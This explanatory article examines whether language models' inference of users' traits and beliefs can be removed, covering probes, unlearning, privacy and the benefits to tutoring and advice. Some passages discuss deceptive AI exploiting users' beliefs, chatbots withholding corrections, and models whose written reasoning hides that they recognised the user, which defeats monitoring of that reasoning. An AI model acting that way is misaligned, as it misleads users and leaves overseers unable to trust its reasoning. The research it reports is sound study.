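# Can a language model's ability to model its users be removed without making it less helpful?

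## What it would mean to remove a model's ability to model its users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that predict how a piece of text continues. While predicting text, these models infer a good deal about the person typing, such as roughly how old they are, how much schooling they have had, what they want and what they have misunderstood, and their replies change to match. Some researchers would like to remove this ability, but much of a chatbot's helpfulness seems to depend on it.

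Suppose a user types: "can u help me write to the bank, need 4000 for a van now my exams are done. ill take the 5 year loan not the 1 year, its 10% either way". The user doesn't state their age or education. The exams suggest they are in their late teens or early twenties, and the spelling suggests modest schooling, though weakly and perhaps wrongly. "Its 10% either way" suggests the user thinks the bank charges the 10% once, when lenders normally charge it every year. With equal monthly payments at 10% a year, £4,000 costs about £220 in interest over one year and about £1,100 over five.

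### From a conversation to a reply

The software splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's list using the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The hidden states encode anything the model infers about the loan-letter user while producing the reply.

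In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a chat as another document for the model to continue. The developer formats the exchange as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's part. The model learns to continue text during pre-training, on books, articles, code and forum posts. Post-training then adjusts it so that the assistant's part is helpful. They argue that to continue a forum thread well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing.

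Why should predicting words reward guesses about the writer? Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy case that makes the reason plain. Imagine an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both. Each article has a single author, whom it does not name. The best prediction of the next statement is then a weighted average:

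P(next statement | text so far) = Σ P(author type | text so far) × P(next statement | author type)

The first factor is a guess about who is writing. If the two sets are large, equal in size and non-overlapping, one statement from set A rules out a B-type author. It also makes an A-type author twice as likely as an O-type, who draws on set A only half the time. After five such statements, the odds favor an A-type over an O-type by 32 to 1. A model that tracks those odds predicts the sixth statement better than one that does not, and training rewards better prediction.

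Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, with no author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the author's type from the hidden state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had inferred the author's type, and that inference affected the text it produced. Web text is far messier than this encyclopedia, but training on it also favors inferring things about the writer wherever they help to predict the words.

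A *user model* is what a language model represents about the person it is talking to, whether or not any of it appears in a reply. *Attribute inference* means working out a trait of the writer, such as age or schooling in the loan letter, from text that does not state it. *Belief inference* means working out what the user thinks, knows or intends, including false beliefs, such as the idea that a five-year loan costs no more than a one-year loan. Psychologists call the broader ability to attribute mental states to others *theory of mind*, and some research on language models uses that term.

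Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, treat a user model as who the language model takes the user to be, which may differ from who the user is. They averaged the user representations of three openly downloadable models over a large set of conversations. In each case the average was a male, European, middle-income, apolitical person with harmless intentions, though only the harmless intentions had high confidence. A model that stopped inferring anything about individual users might therefore still write for this average user.

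### Why there is no stored fact to delete

Chatbot products store facts about people, and users can delete them. ChatGPT, for example, keeps a list of saved memories from past conversations. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of memory from inference. In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help with a short email requesting sick leave from her manager. She has not described her job, her health or how she gets on with her manager, but a model can draw plausible conclusions about all three. Deleting her saved memories would not prevent these inferences, because the model draws them from the email and from general knowledge about workplaces.

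A model can also store personal data in its parameters by memorising training text that contains it. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Memorization* that this risk is limited to the training data, whereas inference works on any text that anyone supplies. In their example, an anonymous commenter complains about getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the commenter is in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. GPT-4 could do this without any record of the commenter because it knew a fact about traffic. Deleting that fact would leave the model knowing less about Australian roads.

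The user model also changes when the user does. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tracked a small model, Llama-3.2 3B, through conversations in which one user took over from another. The model's internal encoding of the user's age group typically updated within about one turn, and immediately if the text announced the switch. Removing user modeling would therefore mean removing a skill the model uses on every message, rather than a piece of knowledge.

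### Reasons to remove it, and the reason to keep it

Privacy is the most familiar objection. Staab and colleagues note that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation counts location and economic or social identity as personal data when they relate to an identifiable person. Place, gender and date of birth are enough to identify about half of the US population. Staab and colleagues also tested tools that strip identifying details from text. These did not solve the problem, because the models could still draw inferences from slang and context.

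How much users mind is less clear. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their chat histories, and the users reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were uncomfortable when an inference misrepresented them, or when it was correct but they wanted it hidden or thought the system shouldn't know it. They were much less willing to let advertisers and outside apps use the inferences than to let the chatbot's provider use them. Eighteen regular users don't represent the public, but their answers suggest that some people object more to who receives an inference than to the system making it.

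The second objection is unequal treatment. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took real conversations from people of known background and added to each a question whose answer should not depend on who asks, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor, whether someone qualifies for a benefit, or what starting salary fits a job. Two open models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave different answers to different groups in all five areas tested. For some groups and areas, the answers differed on more than half of the questions. For medicine and law, the researchers chose the questions each model was least certain about, so the shares in those two areas are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen questions.

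Different people also write about different things. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, tried to separate the two causes. They had about 1,000 US adults write requests for financial advice, then gave the requests to GPT-5.2, which recommended that men hold more of their savings in shares than women. About two-thirds of the gap came from what men and women wrote. The remaining third appeared when the researchers attached a label such as "I am a man" to otherwise identical requests. Removing a model's ability to model gender would mainly affect that last third. In the loan-letter case, the worry is that a user who drops apostrophes gets a less persuasive letter or is nudged towards a more expensive lender.

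The third objection concerns deception and manipulation. A 2024 essay, *Language Models Model Us*, compares a deceptive AI system to a con artist. A long con depends on the victim's continued trust, and a single claim that the victim finds unbelievable can end it, so the con artist needs to understand well what the victim already believes. An AI system that set out to deceive people would need the same understanding. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, adds the risk that people will use the technology for fraud and misinformation. Knowing a user's beliefs would help with any of this more than knowing their age or gender, which are of limited use. For example, a lender's chatbot that had detected the user's mistake about interest could recommend the five-year loan without correcting the mistake.

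But as *Language Models Model Us* also points out, a model should explain gravity very differently to an eight-year-old and to a physics postgraduate. In the loan letter example, an honest adviser would tell the user, unasked, that the longer loan costs nearly £900 more, because the user evidently thinks otherwise. That reply starts from the same inference about the user's beliefs as the predatory one. Safety is another reason to keep the ability, since Holmov and colleagues found that a model's reading of the user's intentions helps determine whether it refuses a harmful request. Nguyen therefore does not call for removing the whole ability, and names unlearning (further training meant to make a model lose something specific) as one of several methods that might keep the useful part and reduce the risk.

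### Four things "removed" could mean

In the weakest sense, removing the ability means that the model does not state what it infers about the user. The reply to the loan-letter user never mentions their age, and if someone asks the model to guess it, the model declines. This addresses one real threat, someone who pastes a stranger's posts into a chatbot and asks where the stranger lives. It does little about anything else, because an unstated inference can still influence the reply. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, gave Claude models the names and email addresses of 280 people and compared the results. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5's reported confidence that it would act as it had just predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower on average. Across the main tests, the models' written reasoning mentioned recognising the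 user in under 1% of trials. The models already had the user's identity and did not need to infer it, but the gap between what affects a reply and what the text mentions is the same.

A model can also fail to report what it encodes. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users*, Llama-3.2 3B tended to answer "child" when asked the user's age group, although its hidden states distinguished the age groups well. Holmov and colleagues warn that suppressing what a model says about its user may make the user model harder to inspect. Removing only these statements could therefore be worse than leaving the model alone for anyone watching for manipulation.

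A stronger demand is that the model not act on the inference. *IP-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark for personalised chat, separates inferring the relevant attributes from using them in the reply, and this demand concerns the second step. The test is to change the cue while keeping the request the same. For example, a correctly spelled version of the loan message should get an equally good letter. Passing this test would address the complaint about unequal treatment, and a model could pass while still encoding the user's schooling. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) stress in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* that being able to decode an attribute from a model's internals does not show that the attribute drives the output.

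Stopping a model from acting on an inference also protects some privacy. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack that uses only an assistant's choices to work out what it has retained about its user. Defences that weakened the influence of that information made the attack less successful, but could also remove useful personalisation. If the rule covered beliefs as well as traits, the loan-letter user would lose the warning about interest.

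A still stricter requirement is that nobody can read the inference from the model's hidden states. Researchers check this with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read a property from those states. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports that several open chatbots encode key user attributes as directions in their hidden states, which simple probes can pick up. The requirement guards against someone who runs the model and can look inside it, such as a platform that wants to sell advertisers a label like "under 25, poor grasp of interest". Completely erasing the inference from the hidden states would also stop the model from using it. But a failed probe does not show that the erasure is complete, since the model's later layers may extract what a simple classifier misses.

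Successful probes also need careful interpretation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamined the conversations used for an earlier set of user-attribute probes by Chen's group and trained classifiers on only the frequencies of words and letter sequences. These classifiers did almost as well as the probes. Language models had written the conversations to display the attributes, so the probes could not establish that the chatbot had a user model, though it may still have had one. The result also shows that erasure can protect privacy only to a limited extent, because the clues are in the message. A platform that can no longer read them from one model's hidden states can still give the message to another model.

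In the strict sense, an ability has been *removed* only if restoring it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it. If the ability no longer shows in ordinary use but is still in the model and easy to bring back, it has been *suppressed*. In a *recovery test*, researchers try to bring the ability back to find out which has happened. *Position* (2026), a paper on how loosely people use the word "unlearning", sets an even stricter standard, that the result should match a model that never trained on the data in question, even if this means losing other capabilities. For user modelling, that data would be more or less everything people have written, so nobody could build the comparison model and still have a chatbot. A standard based on the effort needed to restore the ability is easier to apply.

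Suppression is easily mistaken for removal if one looks only at outputs. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a network that learns to stop outputting one attribute of its input while still outputting others. The unwanted output shrinks, but the attribute may still be recoverable. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 unlearning methods and found that, for most of them, adjusting the network's internal features restored the supposedly deleted information. Those networks classified images, so the result suggests but doesn't show that the same could happen in chat models. The possibility matters in practice because a fraudster who downloads a model can retrain it. If an afternoon of training restores the model's ability to identify users who misunderstand interest, the developer's work has protected nobody from that fraudster.

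## How well models infer user attributes and beliefs, and how this is measured

Showing that an ability has been removed from a model requires a test that would have detected it beforehand. If a chatbot replies "I can't tell" when asked how old the loan-letter user is, that is evidence of removal only if the original model answered correctly. Some models also decline such questions while still acting on the answer, so researchers also examine the assumptions about the user in a model's replies, and the model's hidden states.

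### Asking the model to guess

In the standard test, which Staab and colleagues devised for Reddit comments, a model guesses a person's attributes from what they wrote. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of it. The prompt describes the model as an expert investigator, provides one person's comments and names an attribute. The model has to reason step by step about the content and language of the comments, then give its top three guesses. Staab and colleagues ran their test on 520 real profiles and eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct about 85% of the time, and its top three included the correct answer about 95% of the time.

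People had labelled those profiles by hand, so the scores measure agreement with what a human investigator could discover, which isn't always the truth. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, reports that GPT-4 did about as well as human analysts who had extra context. It also warns that such tests tend to use curated text that contains sensitive information, whereas much of what people write online has nothing to do with the attribute being inferred.

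The Reddit profiles are too sensitive to publish, so other researchers have built substitutes. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on inferring traits from transcribed speech, describes one called SynthPAI, a set of over 7,800 Reddit-style comments written by language models playing invented people. SynthPAI's makers checked their conclusions against real data, but a model playing a 60-year-old may still give more obvious clues to its character's age than a real 60-year-old would.

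*Language Models Model Us* avoids the labelling problem by using dating profiles from 2012 whose writers had stated their own traits. The essay's pseudonymous author, Egg Syntax, gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each profile and asked it to infer one trait at a time.

| Trait | Always naming the most common answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60% | 82% |
| Education (college or not) | 56% | 79% |
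| Age (up to 30, or over) | 53% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

GPT-3.5 scored 67% on sexuality, about the same as its 66% on age, but the middle column shows that a program that always named the most common orientation would have easily beaten it. Egg Syntax also scored the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to each answer, using the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On sexuality GPT-3.5 scored 0.42, worse than the 0.29 for simply quoting the population shares. After a standard correction for overconfidence it scored 0.18, so it had inferred more than its raw guesses showed. The evidence is still weaker than for gender, because its top guess was right only 70% of the time.

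Egg Syntax also tested whether giveaway words or memorised profiles could explain the gender result. Dropping every profile that contained a word revealing the author's gender lowered accuracy only from 90% to 88%. Accuracy was 80% on student essays too recent for GPT-3.5 to have seen in training, so memorised profiles cannot explain most of the result.

The essay suggests another measure, based on how well the model predicts the user's next words, which needs no list of traits. By that definition, a model could lose its understanding of users only by getting worse at predicting what they write, and pre-training teaches models to predict text.

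### Newer models

Current models can often name a text's author as well as infer their traits. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews that the organisers of a 2020 machine-learning conference had never made public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. When it reported at least 25% confidence in a name, it was right 87% of the time.

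Identifying an author depends mostly on the model having seen the author's other writing. Claude Opus 5.5 named the author for 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, 20% for writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Unless the loan-letter user has written a lot online, a model would have to infer the user's traits instead.

More reasoning also raised accuracy, from 8% at low effort to 38% at maximum effort for Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated a little familiar. A developer who tested for removal at low effort could easily conclude that the ability was gone when the model only needed to reason for longer.

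Results for recent models are more mixed on traits. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) gave Google's Gemini models the advertisements people saw online, rather than anything they wrote. Gemini picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket. The models also did better than human annotators on education and employment.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on three texts that ran against stereotype and whose authors' ages were on record. The models misjudged the ages, their confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy, and explaining their reasoning did not correct the mistakes. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results suggest that the models guess age partly from what a typical teenager sounds like. The loan-letter user could be a 45-year-old who types fast and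 has just finished an evening course.

Wrong guesses matter because a model can act on them just as it acts on right ones. If a model mistakes a 45-year-old for a student and writes a less assertive letter for them, the user is still treated unequally, even though an accuracy test would score the guess as a failed inference.

### What replies take for granted

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, measured "revealed beliefs", the assumptions behind a model's answers, whether or not they are true. For example, to test whether a model thinks a user lives in Tokyo, one can ask it where to renew a driving licence and see whether it mentions an office there. A second model reads each answer and judges which trait the answer assumes.

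Finding suitable questions was hard. When asked for a story about the user, Llama 3.1 almost always made the main character a woman, whoever the user was. For PRISM, a set of real conversations, the researchers found only two requests that worked, a made-up Wikipedia summary box and a made-up obituary. Both worked only for gender, and only in the smaller of the two Llama models studied.

Asking the models directly was no more reliable. In the PRISM conversations, the smaller model gave the user's gender correctly 56% of the time, not far above chance. Ordinary chats seem to reveal gender much less than dating profiles do. The larger model was right 26% of the time when answering freely and 6% when choosing from a list. Choosing at random from the list would have done better, so ignorance alone cannot explain the 6%. Judged by these answers, the larger model would have seemed unable to infer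 gender even before any attempt to remove that ability. Choi and colleagues note that gender is a sensitive subject for models to talk about, and suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve.

Reading a model's written reasoning can similarly fail to reveal that it has recognised the user. Zhong and colleagues extended their work on recognised users to 24 models from six families, focusing on Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. When the prompt named her as the user, 22 of the 24 models became less confident that they would act as they had just predicted. The drop was statistically significant for 16 of them, and no model became significantly more confident. The user's identity appeared in 64% of the reasoning from GLM-4.6, an older model, and in 30% from Claude Opus 4.5. It appeared in under 3% from the newest Claude and GPT models, though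 the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash was still 63%. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that most newer models had stopped recognising the user, although their behaviour still changed.

ChatGPT's saved memories show what a deployed product records about people. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 regular users who had obtained their data under European law and donated it. The researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and found a request in only 4% of cases. They counted the other 96% as created unprompted. The search could miss requests in unusual words, so the true share of unprompted memories is probably a little lower.

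GPT-4o then sorted the memories by content. It labeled 52% as psychological, meaning they recorded something such as an emotion, a goal or a belief. One recorded the user's fear of failure, particularly in big career decisions. It also found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of memories, and especially sensitive kinds such as health information in 7%. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to store sensitive information unless the user asks. GPT-4o's labels are rough, though. On a sample of 100 memories, two human annotators agreed with each other about the personal-data categories 88% of the time, and with GPT-4o 74% of the time.

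These numbers reflect what ChatGPT keeps more than what it infers. Dash and colleagues traced 84% of the memories directly to something in the user's own conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a memory that went further than the conversation. A user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user "likes Nirvana", which the researchers rated as weakly supported. ChatGPT may also have inferred things it didn't save. After training open models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories, the researchers concluded that running this process on every message would expose still more sensitive information.

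### What a probe score can show

Probes can measure what a model has inferred about a user even when the model refuses to state it. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-13B-Chat, using conversations in which a language model played users of known age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The best probes identified these attributes with 94% to 98% accuracy. They were less accurate in a trial with 19 real people, where average accuracy started at about 55% and rose to about 80% as the chats went on. The participants could see the probes' readings while they typed, which may have changed how they wrote.

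In a talk about this work, Viegas (2024), a member of the team, asked whether such probes detect attributes of the user or only of the user's words. For example, the probe for socioeconomic status classifies a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" as wealthy. The model may have inferred that the user is wealthy, or the probe may only be detecting the word "Rolls-Royce" in the hidden states, having learned to associate it with rich characters. In the second case, the probe might also classify a valet who mentions parking Rolls-Royces as wealthy.

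In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg turned this worry into a measurement. The floor is the accuracy of a word-count classifier. The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could reach from the full text, which Garg set at 100% for these probes. What counts is how much of the gap between them a probe covers:

share of the gap covered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some well-known probes do well by this standard. Researchers trained one to tell true statements from false ones on statements comparing numbers, then tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations. It was right 97% of the time, while the word-count classifier scored 49%, no better than chance. The probe covered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the gap between the classifier's score and perfect accuracy.

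Word counts alone predicted user attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy, which left Chen's probes almost no room to do better. Every probe built for reading attributes fell within this baseline's margin of error, so the probes' high accuracy is not evidence for or against a user model. A model computes its hidden states from the conversation, so they can't contain more information about the user than the conversation does. A probe can at best show that the model has made that information easier to extract, and these conversations couldn't show this because word counts already extracted it about as well.

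Harder conversations would be a better test of probes. When Garg trained the word-count classifiers on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, their accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. A probe that stayed accurate after the same switch would be more convincing.

Chen and colleagues also had evidence that word counts can't explain. When they shifted the chatbot's hidden states along the direction for a different kind of user, without changing the conversation, its answers changed to suit that user. This shows that the direction can influence replies, but not how much the model relies on it without this intervention.

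*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* found that Llama-3.2 3B encoded its users' age groups but was poor at both naming them and acting on them. Pushing the model's hidden states further towards the user's actual age group improved both.

For someone worried about stolen data, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) considers an attacker who never sees the text but captures the recurrent state, a running summary of the text that some models carry. Across 300 invented authors, the attacker's estimates of age were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The wording baseline also matters less here, because the attacker has no words to count.

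### Reading the user model and writing to it

An ordinary probe needs labelled examples of each attribute. Choi and colleagues instead trained a copy of the language model, called a decoder, to answer written questions about the original's hidden states, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" In the training examples, a background instruction described the user, who then asked a question, and the decoder received only the hidden states for that question. For instance, the instruction might say that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user would then ask how many calories to eat a day. The calorie question doesn't reveal how often the user exercises, so if the decoder can recover this, the model must have carried the information forward from the instruction. Chen's probes could not establish that.

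On the PRISM conversations, the decoder for the smaller Llama model identified users' gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at detecting the gender the model assumed than the user's actual gender. The decoder for the larger model identified users' gender correctly 47% of the time, well above the scores for direct questions but no better than guessing between men and women.

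In one experiment, the researchers adjusted a model's hidden states until the decoder's output changed to a different user attribute, then checked whether the model's behaviour had changed to match. It had when the decoder read every layer, but when the decoder read only a single middle layer, the model went on treating the user much as before. An erasure method tuned against one probe could fail in the same way, with the model still using an attribute that the probe no longer detects.

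In Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe another way to read a model's hidden states. One model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the hidden state from that description. The descriptions revealed user traits such as gender, and the method worked on models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6. However, training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the descriptions are better treated as leads to follow up than as measurements.

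Holmov and colleagues built Belief Self-Distillation, a method that reads and rewrites a language model's user model. They took about 58,000 conversations, a little under half of them ordinary chats and the rest adversarial prompts. For each one, they asked the language model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, such as education, income and intent. They define its user model as the probabilities it gave to the options.

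They then trained two matrices, which are grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. The read map, A, compresses a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers into a list v of 128:

v = A h

The write map, B, adds that information to the hidden state of a second copy of the model:

new h = h + B v

The second copy receives a multiple-choice question about the user but not the conversation. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match those the model gives when it has the conversation. The second copy gets information about this user only through v, so v has to contain what the model needs to describe them.

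Compressing the hidden states to 128 numbers had little effect on probe scores, which stayed within four points of those from the full hidden states in all three models tested (Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo-3 7B).

Many earlier studies trained their probes on stated cues, where a sentence that reveals a trait is placed before an unrelated request. Holmov and colleagues built stated-cue probes and tested them on natural conversations. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare answers as heavily as common ones. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 on further stated-cue examples and 0.43 on natural conversations. Scores fell just as steeply on the other two models. Llama probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both kinds of text.

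Part of the fall may be because the probes had to predict the stated trait in one test and the model's own guess in the other. Even so, a stated-cue probe is a poor check on removal, because it could miss most of what a model infers from ordinary chats, and a developer might then wrongly conclude that the removal had worked. Zhong and colleagues saw a related difference in behaviour. Claude discussed the user's identity in up to 25% of its reasoning when a prompt said outright that the user tested AI models for misalignment, but in under 1% when the prompt gave names and ordinary professional backgrounds.

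Holmov and colleagues tested writing by trying to change one attribute at a time and counting how often the model's answer about it flipped. In Llama, writing through the 128 numbers flipped 78% of the targeted answers, compared with 21% for pushing the full hidden state directly and 13% for a random push of the same size. The advantage was smaller in the other models. The 78% figure is favourable because it comes from the best of several strengths and from the same kind of questions the maps were trained on.

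Changing one attribute also flipped, on average, 37% of the answers about the 12 untargeted attributes. Some of these flips are reasonable, since learning that a person went to university may well change a guess about their income. But the result suggests that these attributes are hard to change separately, and that a method that erased one might alter several.

When the researchers changed only Llama's inference about the user's intent, from hostile to harmless, its refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%, even though refusal behaviour played no part in the training. Changing the inferred gender had no more effect than random noise. The 128 numbers therefore capture something about intent that affects whether the model refuses.

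### Following a false belief

None of these methods explains how a model keeps track of what someone wrongly believes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps for very simple stories, mainly in Llama-3-70B. Here is a story of the kind they used:

Bob fills a bottle with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see what the other is doing. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

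As the model processes the story, it labels each character, object and drink by order of appearance. It labels Bob, the bottle and the beer as first in their categories, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as second. The hidden state at the word "coffee" holds the labels for Carla, the cup and the coffee, which together record that Carla put the coffee in the cup.

When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the text. In the binding lookback, it looks back for the drink that carries the same two labels and retrieves "second drink". In the answer lookback, it looks back again for the second drink and retrieves "coffee". If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, no drink carries the labels for both Bob and the cup, and the correct answer is that he doesn't know.

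The evidence comes from transplanting hidden states between stories. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the question is "tea" and the label that leads to it is "first drink". Prakash and colleagues copied the hidden state at the end of this story into the original one. When they copied it at a late layer, after the model had fetched the word, the answer became "tea". At a somewhat earlier layer, the answer became "beer". This is wrong for both stories, but it is the expected result if the transplant carries the label "first drink" and the model looks it up in the original story, where the first drink is beer. The pattern held across 80 stories.

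The model uses a third lookback to account for what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model attaches a label to that sentence. When it processes later words, it uses the label to retrieve information about Carla, and its answer about Bob changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The researchers are less sure exactly what information the model retrieves.

The lookback experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so the results show how it succeeds but not how often. The stories also state who did what and who could see it, whereas the loan-letter user never states the mistaken belief about interest. A model has to infer that belief from what it knows about loans and common mistakes, and the experiments don't cover that step. They explain how a model can keep track of whose belief it is once it has identified the belief.

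That part of belief inference would be very hard to remove by itself. The same labels let a model track which drink is in which cup, and similar mechanisms help it track people and objects in other kinds of text. Without them, a model might no longer attribute the mistake about interest to the user, but it would also struggle to follow a contract between two parties.

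## How much helpfulness and safety depend on modelling the user

Removing user modelling would damage some kinds of help far more than others. A chatbot can explain what interest is without any information about the person asking, but to warn the loan-letter user about the five-year loan, it has to identify what that user has misunderstood.

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that compare a model's answers with and without information about the user. The model keeps its ability to model users in both cases. These experiments show how much a model benefits from being told about users explicitly, and it probably benefits less from what it has to infer from spelling and phrasing. A method that stopped a model from using even what people say about themselves would make its answers much worse than one that stopped only the inference.

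### Which kinds of help need a user model

Factual accuracy depends least on modelling the user, because most factual questions have the same answer whoever asks. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) includes a check on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Models gave way when a user challenged their answers, but describing the user to them had no systematic effect on this.

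The right level for an answer depends on the user, though mistakes in one direction matter more. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had GPT-4o try to correct people's financial misconceptions. Participants rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions from −100 to 100, then discussed with GPT-4o the one they agreed with most. The chatbot aimed its arguments at the participant's level of financial sophistication, at least three levels above it, or at least three levels below it.

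Among the 289 people in the analysis, arguments matched to their level reduced agreement by about 54 points. Arguments pitched too low reduced it by about 29 points less than matched ones, and participants found them less convincing. Arguments pitched too high worked about as well as matched ones. With users like these, a chatbot with no information about them could avoid most of the loss by pitching its arguments high.

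That wouldn't work for everyone. The participants were American adults in full-time work, and a child would fare worse with an answer meant for a postgraduate. The two groups may also have differed in more than the arguments they received, because 80% of the group given simple arguments remained after exclusions, compared with only 44% of the matched group.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) found that users were less satisfied when a model underestimated their expertise, especially on complex tasks. However, software estimated both the expertise and the satisfaction, and the link is only a correlation. Models also miss the level they aim for, which reduces the benefit of knowing the user's level. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people acting as educators often thought a model's explanation was meant for a different level of schooling than the one it was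 written for.

When a request is ambiguous, a language model can ask the user what they want instead of relying on a user model. The loan-letter user might want a formal application or a short note asking about terms, and one question would settle it. However, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely ask, even though they can recognise ambiguity to some extent when told to look for it. They asked even less often when given retrieved background text. A language model that lost its user model would probably keep guessing, with less information, unless its developer also trained it to ask more questions, which users would have to spend time answering.

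A language model can sometimes detect a user's mistaken premise without modelling the user. If a user writes that banks charge interest only once, the model can spot the error using facts about banks. But the user in the loan-letter example never states the mistake outright, so the model has to infer the mistaken belief.

Models are unreliable even in the easier case. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models with questions that took false claims for granted, some more strongly than others. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 8B was right 80% of the time when the presupposition was weakest and 55% when it was strongest. GPT-OSS 20B, on medium reasoning, fell from 79% to 30%. Since only the wording of the question changed, the models must often have had the information needed to correct the user and failed to use it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026)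 found that routine task requests, such as analysing the effects of a merger that never happened, also make models less likely to correct false claims. The loan letter is a routine task request, so a current model might well write it without a warning.

In another experiment, Ross and colleagues told one chatbot to correct participants' misconceptions and another only to discuss them. With the first chatbot, agreement with the misconception fell by about 49 points more than in a group that spent the time on an unrelated task. The second had no measurable effect on average, but it left 28% of its participants more convinced than before, compared with 11% in the unrelated-task group. Both chatbots had access to the misconception, but this did not measurably reduce average agreement without an instruction to correct it.

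Tutoring depends, almost by definition, on inferring what the pupil believes. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has added the numerators and added the denominators, and a tutor has to work that out to correct the method as well as the answer. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey, describes tutoring as a loop in which the tutor infers what the learner understands, chooses the next step based on that, and revises the inference after seeing what the learner does. It also warns that a model trained to be correct will usually just give the full answer.

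Experiments with adaptive tutors give some idea of how much modelling the user helps. *AdaTutor* (2026) describes a tutor that chooses its teaching strategy to suit the student's work so far. After five turns it did significantly better than the strongest rival on three sets of maths and science problems. GPT-4.1-mini also tutored better with this tutor's choices of strategy than when it kept to one strategy throughout. *RegulaTutor* (2026) reports a smaller effect. Fixing the teaching policy instead of letting it adapt lowered the score for teaching from 3.34 to 3.20, or about 4%. In both cases the less adaptive tutor could still read the student's work and respond to it, so a tutor that could not tell what its student was thinking would presumably do worse.

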